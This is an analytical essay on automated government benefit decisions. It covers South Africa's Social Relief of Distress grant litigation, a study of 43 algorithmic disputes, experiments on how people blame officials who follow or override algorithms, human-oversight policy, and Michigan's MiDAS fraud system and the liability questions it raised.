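South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults under 60 who couldn't support themselves. It paid R350 a month at first and now pays R370, about US$23. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who gets it. People answer questions online, and software checks their details against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records. It also checks with their bank how much money was deposited that month. If the total exceeds R624, SASSA refuses the grant.

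The bank check counts money regardless of what it was for. Two lawyers writing in the Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. The money passes through the account in a week, but SASSA's system counts it as the collector's own means. Loans and money held for someone without a bank account cause the same problem.

People stay on the databases after losing a job, so the software can treat an unemployed person as employed. In a 2021 report, a university research unit estimated that outdated employment data could be excluding 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. Roberts (2026) reports that the challengers cited a 33% error rate in the databases and said that 99% of appeals failed. The rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so a failed appeal is weak evidence that the refusal was right.

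### The fall in recipients

In April 2022 the government issued new rules that required people to apply online, lowered the income limit to R350 and gave the bank check priority over the databases when the two conflicted. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, writing for allAfrica, compares the 5.6 million with the 16 million people who received the grant early on, and attributes the fall to the digital process.

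Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, according to the court's figures. SASSA approved 69% of applications both before the change (10.9 million) and after it (5.6 million), so there is no sign in these figures that the bank checks were rejecting a larger share of applicants. Almost all of the immediate fall in approvals came from the drop in applications. Some people may have been unable to apply online, and others may have seen that they were over the new limit.

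The checks may have had a larger effect later. After a lawsuit by another civil society group, the government raised the limit to R624. By March 2023 applications had recovered to 14 million, but SASSA approved only 8.3 million, or 59%, a lower rate than before despite the higher limit. Better-off people may have started applying again, but faulty checks would also lower the approval rate.

### The High Court's ruling

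The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a grassroots movement, brought the case in 2023. Because they could sue in the public interest, they didn't have to base the whole case on one rejected application. They still needed evidence of what was happening to people, and the institute says they filed 79 sworn statements from grant applicants.

South Africa's constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must expand over time within its available resources. On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala found that the rules violated this right. He agreed that a large grant needs safeguards against fraud. But he concluded that the government was using them to exclude eligible people and save money, since it estimated that 18.3 million people qualified and had budgeted for at most 10.5 million.

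His order had these main parts:

- People must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, so gifts and one-off payments don't count.
- The rules that allow the database and bank checks are invalid.
- People may submit new evidence when they appeal.
- Within four months, the government must produce plans to raise the grant and the income limit, and to fix its failure to pay people it had approved.

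Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants weren't receiving their money each month, so even a correct decision often failed to help.

The government had made the challengers' task easier by accepting that its databases were unreliable and that the appeal process was too narrow. The bank checks were more contested, and the judge went further than he had to by striking them down. The challengers had suggested an alternative under which SASSA would ignore the results of the checks for the time being and report within six months on how it would fix them. Without the checks, SASSA has only people's own declarations and the online questions, which may not be enough to find someone who hides a salary. It might have been better to let the software flag a deposit but require SASSA to ask the applicant about it before refusing them.

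### The appeal of August 2026

The judge gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, according to allAfrica. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (allAfrica) reports that the grant was still online-only and that SASSA still checked bank accounts every month.

One of the two main arguments from the government's lawyers was that replacing the automated process with human decisions for about 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis". The challengers' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that the order would only give new applicants the option of applying in person. This is a good answer about applications, but it doesn't address how SASSA would check incomes afterwards. The judges seemed doubtful about the online rule in particular, and one asked about people too poor to buy a phone.

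The other argument was cost. The Treasury said a larger grant and a higher income limit could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. Brickhill pointed out that the R20 increase in 2024 had cost only about R2 billion (R20 × 12 months × 8.5 million people), and said his clients wanted increases of that sort. Neither figure gives the cost of correcting wrongful refusals alone, although the government told the High Court that a narrower definition of income could cost up to R60 billion more a year.

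Brickhill also argued that if the government can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies, it should change the eligibility rules openly. That seems right whatever the grant costs, because Parliament and voters can debate a lower income limit more easily than the number of people an outdated database excludes.

The judges reserved their decision and still hadn't given it in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The Treasury has insisted that the government wait for the ruling before approving a permanent income support policy, so the challengers' case is now delaying a reform that might help the same people.

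### Forty-three disputes compared

Three cases are too few to show which features are typical. Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 disputes about AI and other algorithmic systems, many of them run by companies. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier studies and the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable institution, and stopped collecting when further cases no longer added new kinds of behaviour.

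They found four kinds of challenger:

- people directly affected, who usually complain or sue after a loss;
- public interest groups, which support those people or act for a wider population;
- unions, professional bodies and groups of employees, which sometimes object before any harm occurs;
- regulators and other oversight bodies.

Regulators normally have power over the institutions they challenge, but Pi and colleagues include them among the challengers because gaps in the law can leave them almost as weak as the others. European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, but the company has largely avoided paying because it is based in the United States.

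The institutions responded in six ways, often using several in the same dispute:

| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Deny responsibility | Workday, a software company, said that employers made the hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas stressed that some people had gained hours of home care |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Arkansas said that people had to finish its own appeals before suing |
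| Defend the system | The UK's prime minister called an exam grading system "robust" |
| Keep the system secret | Idaho called its budget formula a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas adjusted individual cases but resisted an audit |

Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled and older people on Medicaid could have. Nearly half of the recipients lost a substantial number of hours. Officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than human assessors, who might show favouritism. The state's supreme court rejected the argument that recipients had to exhaust the state's own appeals before going to court. Some recipients got back pay. The state abandoned the system after lawsuits and a public outcry.

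Pi and colleagues recorded what institutions said and did, so the table doesn't show whether a particular defence was honest or sound. They acknowledge that blaming a human operator can sometimes be correct. A human assessor may well have favourites, and a requirement to appeal before suing is a common legal rule.

### Why some disputes end quickly

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected how the disputes turned out:

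- how concrete the harm was, and whether people could trace it to someone;
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted attention;
- what it would cost the institution to give way, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether anyone could enforce a result;
- how the challengers defined the problem.

Most of these factors favoured the students in the dispute over the UK's exam grades. The pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, and the authorities used an algorithm to award A-level grades, which decide many university places. Students could see at once that they had lost marks and who was responsible, and they protested in public. The government also had a ready alternative, because teachers had already assessed their pupils. It dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades that same year.

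Idaho's plaintiffs could also prove harm and identify who had caused it, but the state had no alternative ready. Somebody had to find or build one, test it and train assessors to use it. The case fits another observation by Pi and colleagues, that proof of harm matters most at the start of a dispute and enforcement matters most after a win. They advise challengers to plan for enforcement as a separate stage. Idaho's plaintiffs did much of this. The court kept control of the case and their budgets had interim protection, but they were still waiting nine years after the settlement.

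The obstacle in South Africa is the cost of paying millions more people; letting them apply at an office is fairly cheap. The government therefore has a strong reason to keep fighting in court, even though it accepts that its databases are unreliable.

These comparisons are useful for planning a campaign, but they don't test the five factors, because Pi and colleagues drew the factors from the same 43 cases they used them to explain. To test the factors, researchers would have to score new disputes on each one before knowing the outcomes, then check whether the scores predicted them.

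### Disputes that nobody sees

The sample also contains only disputes that reached the news, a court or a public database, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. It probably exaggerates how often institutions resist, because it leaves out agencies that fix a faulty rule after a quiet complaint. It probably also exaggerates how often challengers achieve anything, because it leaves out people who give up after one unanswered letter.

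Researchers therefore can't estimate how often challenges succeed from the share of the 43 cases that ended in victory, and they can't correct for the missing cases without knowing how many there are. Tribunals and ombudsmen could help by publishing anonymised counts of complaints about each system, including those the agency settled. Robodebt's 220 tribunal rulings would then have been visible while the government was still sending out debts.

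## Who answers for the outcome

The Australian government paid for Robodebt, but no judge ruled on whether any official had committed misfeasance. Officials still have to think about blame long before any case reaches court. When Ruth's caseworker opens a file, she probably has some idea of who will be blamed if the decision turns out badly.

### Four outcomes and the blame for each

| What the official does | Who can expect blame | What this teaches officials |
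| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a wrong output | The official, the agency and the system's designers, if anyone notices the error | Agreeing is easier to defend |
| Overrides a right output | Mainly the official, whose name and reasons are in the file | Override only when certain |
| Follows a right output | Nobody, and the system may get the credit | Checking wasn't worth the time |
| Overrides a wrong output | Nobody, though an auditor may still question the override | Good overrides bring more paperwork than praise |

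Legal scholars have worried most about the cases in the first two rows. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes one of them, Surden, on a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise-looking number that the judge ignored, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it in her own defence.

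Some evidence suggests that judges think this way. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, cited by Ozer and colleagues, found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they are wrong. The judges may also just have found the recommendation persuasive.

Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, *F* the blame for following a wrong output and *O* the blame for overriding a right one. She will override only if *pF* > (1 − *p*)*O*, which means that

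*p* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

If *O* and *F* are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right, as she would if she only wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible. If *O* is three times *F*, she has to be more than 75% sure that the output is wrong. So the worry about deference depends on whether people blame officials more for overriding.

### What experiments find about blame

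Ozer and colleagues tested this by having 2,765 Americans read about a judge who sentenced a repeat drunk driver to probation. The driver later killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison.

Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. When the judge overrode a recommendation of prison, the increase was about 6%, and the difference between the two increases was too small to be meaningful. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect.

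In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically significant. But when the judge overrode the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than those who trusted them least. Some participants who blamed her for agreeing with it seem to have felt that she had given up her duty to judge for herself.

Newer experiments also give little sign that people excuse a human because a machine was involved:

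- In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one, but they punished the person who followed the advice equally in both cases.
- In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people imagined approving loans with a partner. They took more responsibility for a bad outcome when the partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague.
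- *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reversed the roles in a story about hacking bank accounts, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. Participants then judged the human more blameworthy.

None of these involved a caseworker with a queue of claims, and hacking a bank is a long way from approving a nil award.

Results for whole organisations are less consistent. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for errors when AI had made or assisted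 the decision. The difference can't be attributed to national culture alone, because one experiment was about discrimination and the other about errors.

The Dutch participants also assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. This gives an agency that wants to avoid blame a reason to buy its software rather than develop it.

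These experiments probably differ most from a benefits office in that participants learn of any mistake from the story itself, while in an office somebody has to find it first. If a quality team reads every override but only one wrong refusal in ten is found, then *F* is effectively a tenth of *O*, even if people would blame both mistakes equally. The official then has to be 91% sure before overriding (1 ÷ 1.1). The fear that Surden describes could therefore be reasonable even though the public doesn't share the attitude behind it. None of these experiments included managers or auditors, whose opinion probably matters more to a caseworker's career than the public's.

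Visibility can also push judges towards detention, since a released defendant who kills someone makes the news, while nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have done no harm. In the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, the judge's decision always ended in a death, so they don't cover the last two rows of the table.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation while the person is harmed.

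One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was enough water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but early news coverage focused on human error.

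In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The operators and the driver made mistakes, or may have, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. Her concept of a crumple zone describes a mismatch between blame and control, but it doesn't measure how much blame would be fair. For a caseworker, it helps to ask whether she had the authority to change the output, the information to see that it was wrong and the time to look. Australia's aged care assessors lack that authority, so they are a clear example of a crumple zone when the department blames them for wrong results. The American bail judges could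 override for any reason, so it is much harder to call them one.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and she misses the error, she gets the blame. Adding a person to a system can make it look safer while mostly changing who is at fault.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green makes a similar argument about government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks they share two flaws.

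Green identifies two problems with policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Green cites research showing that they defer to wrong outputs, reject good ones and judge an algorithm's accuracy badly. The second is that if the safeguard doesn't work, it creates a false sense of security and helps agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. It also lets agencies and suppliers blame frontline staff. For instance, after facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police leadership blamed poor work by investigators.

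Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency couldn't adopt the system without their approval. The agency would also track overrides once the system was running.

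*Algorithmic governance*, a Finnish survey of 842 senior administrators and 3,245 citizens about algorithms in child protection, found that both groups saw decisions as more legitimate when a human had discretion over them. Transparency also increased perceived legitimacy in both groups. These findings support the claim that oversight makes systems more acceptable, but that is only half of Green's second argument, since people may be right to prefer a system that an official can correct.

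Green's first argument looks too sweeping, since Allegheny's hotline staff and Swedish caseworkers caught some of an algorithm's mistakes when they had facts it lacked. But his proposal would allow oversight where there is evidence that it works. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he still doubts that reviewers with many cases and tight schedules can reliably catch mistakes.

Requiring approval in advance could also harm people if it keeps a useful tool out of an office whose existing process is bad. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in nearly half of their refusals of food assistance in 2023, US states made the wrong decision or gave inadequate notice. More than a third of unemployment applicants waited over a month for benefits during much of 2020. Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure and compare the errors in human and automated decisions.

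Democratic approval does not guarantee a good system. Australia's Parliament debated the NDIS bill and still let software make discretionary judgments. Green's requirement for evidence probably matters more than democratic approval.

### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

No caseworker was responsible for most of the fraud accusations made by Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software looked for discrepancies in a person's records and sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, they could automatically be found to have committed fraud. The state could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

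According to Gilman, the system worked from incomplete data, miscalculated amounts and didn't distinguish fraud from an innocent mistake. Some of its calculations spread earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did.

Both Gilman and Ho and colleagues attach the well-known 93% error rate to the roughly 40,000 automated accusations. The figure actually comes from the agency's first review, of about 22,000 cases. By 2017 the agency had reviewed the rest:

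| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share that was wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

An estimate of 37,000 false automated accusations, based on the 93%, is therefore about 3,000 too high. The second row is at least as troubling, because nearly half of the findings with human involvement were wrong, even though that error rate was much lower. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the table doesn't show how many errors the staff prevented, but it does show that their involvement was a poor guarantee of a correct finding.

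### Who could be liable

The people accused by MiDAS had three possible targets, and each raised a different legal problem.

The federal civil rights statute allows damages claims against people who act for a state, but not against the state agency itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a lawsuit begun in 2015, claimants relied instead on Michigan's constitution. The state's supreme court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that they could seek money from the agency for taking their property without due process. It didn't decide that the agency owed each of them damages, but the state settled for $20 million later that year.

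*Cahoo* was a federal case against agency staff and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public employees from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the appeals court denied them immunity from the due process claim at that early stage, because people's right to notice and a hearing was already clearly established. The claimants still had to prove what each official had done.

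A private contractor is liable under the same federal statute only if its work counts as action by the state and claimants can connect their losses to its part of the system. In 2023 the appeals court upheld judgment for the remaining defendants, finding that the claimants lacked the evidence to support their claims against those defendants.

The agency paid, and *Cahoo* produced no damages judgment against the individuals and companies. This is a legal example of the problem of many hands, because it was easier to show that the whole process was unfair than to show which person or supplier had caused one claimant's loss. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to map a system's supply chain early. This would help them trace who caused a loss, though the companies and the agency hold much of the evidence.

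Legislators can set rules in advance for dividing responsibility. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a new Colorado law under which courts in certain discrimination cases allocate fault between the developer of a decision tool and the organisation using it. A claimant would still need evidence of what each party did.

### Records that would help trace responsibility

**A named decision-maker.** If Ruth's letter named the official who approved her nil award, she would know whom to ask and a tribunal would know whom to question. The name wouldn't show whether that official had read the file or could have changed the result. Naming only the caseworker could even leave them blamed for a result they had little control over. The agency should also record who made the payroll record final, who approved the software and who set the threshold for fraud flags. *Crisis Governance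 at the Joints* (2026) treats such tracing as a condition of meaningful human control, and it requires a responsible person or institution that understands what the system can do, so a signature from someone without that understanding wouldn't be enough, even if it completed the record.

An agency can keep every version of its code, rules and thresholds, with the date and approver of each change. If it also keeps the inputs to each case, an investigator can rerun Ruth's April claim and get the same result of zero. Such a record would have shown when US immigration officials removed "release" from their tool's recommendations. It wouldn't show that the figure of 1,600 was false, or what the caseworker was thinking. Even a full explanation can mislead about an official's reasoning, as when eCAT examiners decided first and filled in the steps afterwards.

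A useful published override log would give the number of outputs, the number and direction of overrides, the reasons for them and the software version. Suppose one office overrides 2% of nil awards and another overrides 12%. The rates alone don't show which office is right. But if officials in the second office gave duplicated payroll entries as a reason for nine in ten of their overrides, the log reveals a fault that a programmer can fix and that the first office may be missing.

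The log would miss corrections that caseworkers made to the earnings before running the software, and wrong outputs that everyone accepted. Publication could also make officials more afraid to override. Agencies can reduce that risk by publishing figures for offices instead of individuals, and by asking officials to explain briefly a random sample of acceptances too.

**Independent review of patterns.** Reviewers outside the agency need a random sample of all decisions to find the errors that nobody disputed. Suppose they check 1,000 claims, of which 700 were valid and 300 weren't, and find 60 wrong refusals and ten wrong payments. In that sample, the agency refused 8.6% of the valid claims and paid 3.3% of the invalid ones.

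*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains that such a lopsided pattern can be justified if one kind of error does society more harm than the other. Otherwise, the people who designed or chose the system may be avoiding the errors their overseers notice. In a benefits agency, auditors look for overpayments, while a wrong refusal may go unnoticed if the claimant gives up. The pattern can't prove anyone's motive or show whether Ruth's own award is right. To investigate those questions, reviewers would have to ask for the design documents and reopen individual files.

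Regular evaluation is practical even for a large agency with limited money. Ho and colleagues point to the US tax authority, which has long assessed the service on its telephone help lines and continued to do so after adding automated assistance. Michigan could have started much smaller, by checking 100 automated accusations in the first month. At an error rate of 85%, it would have found about 85 false ones.
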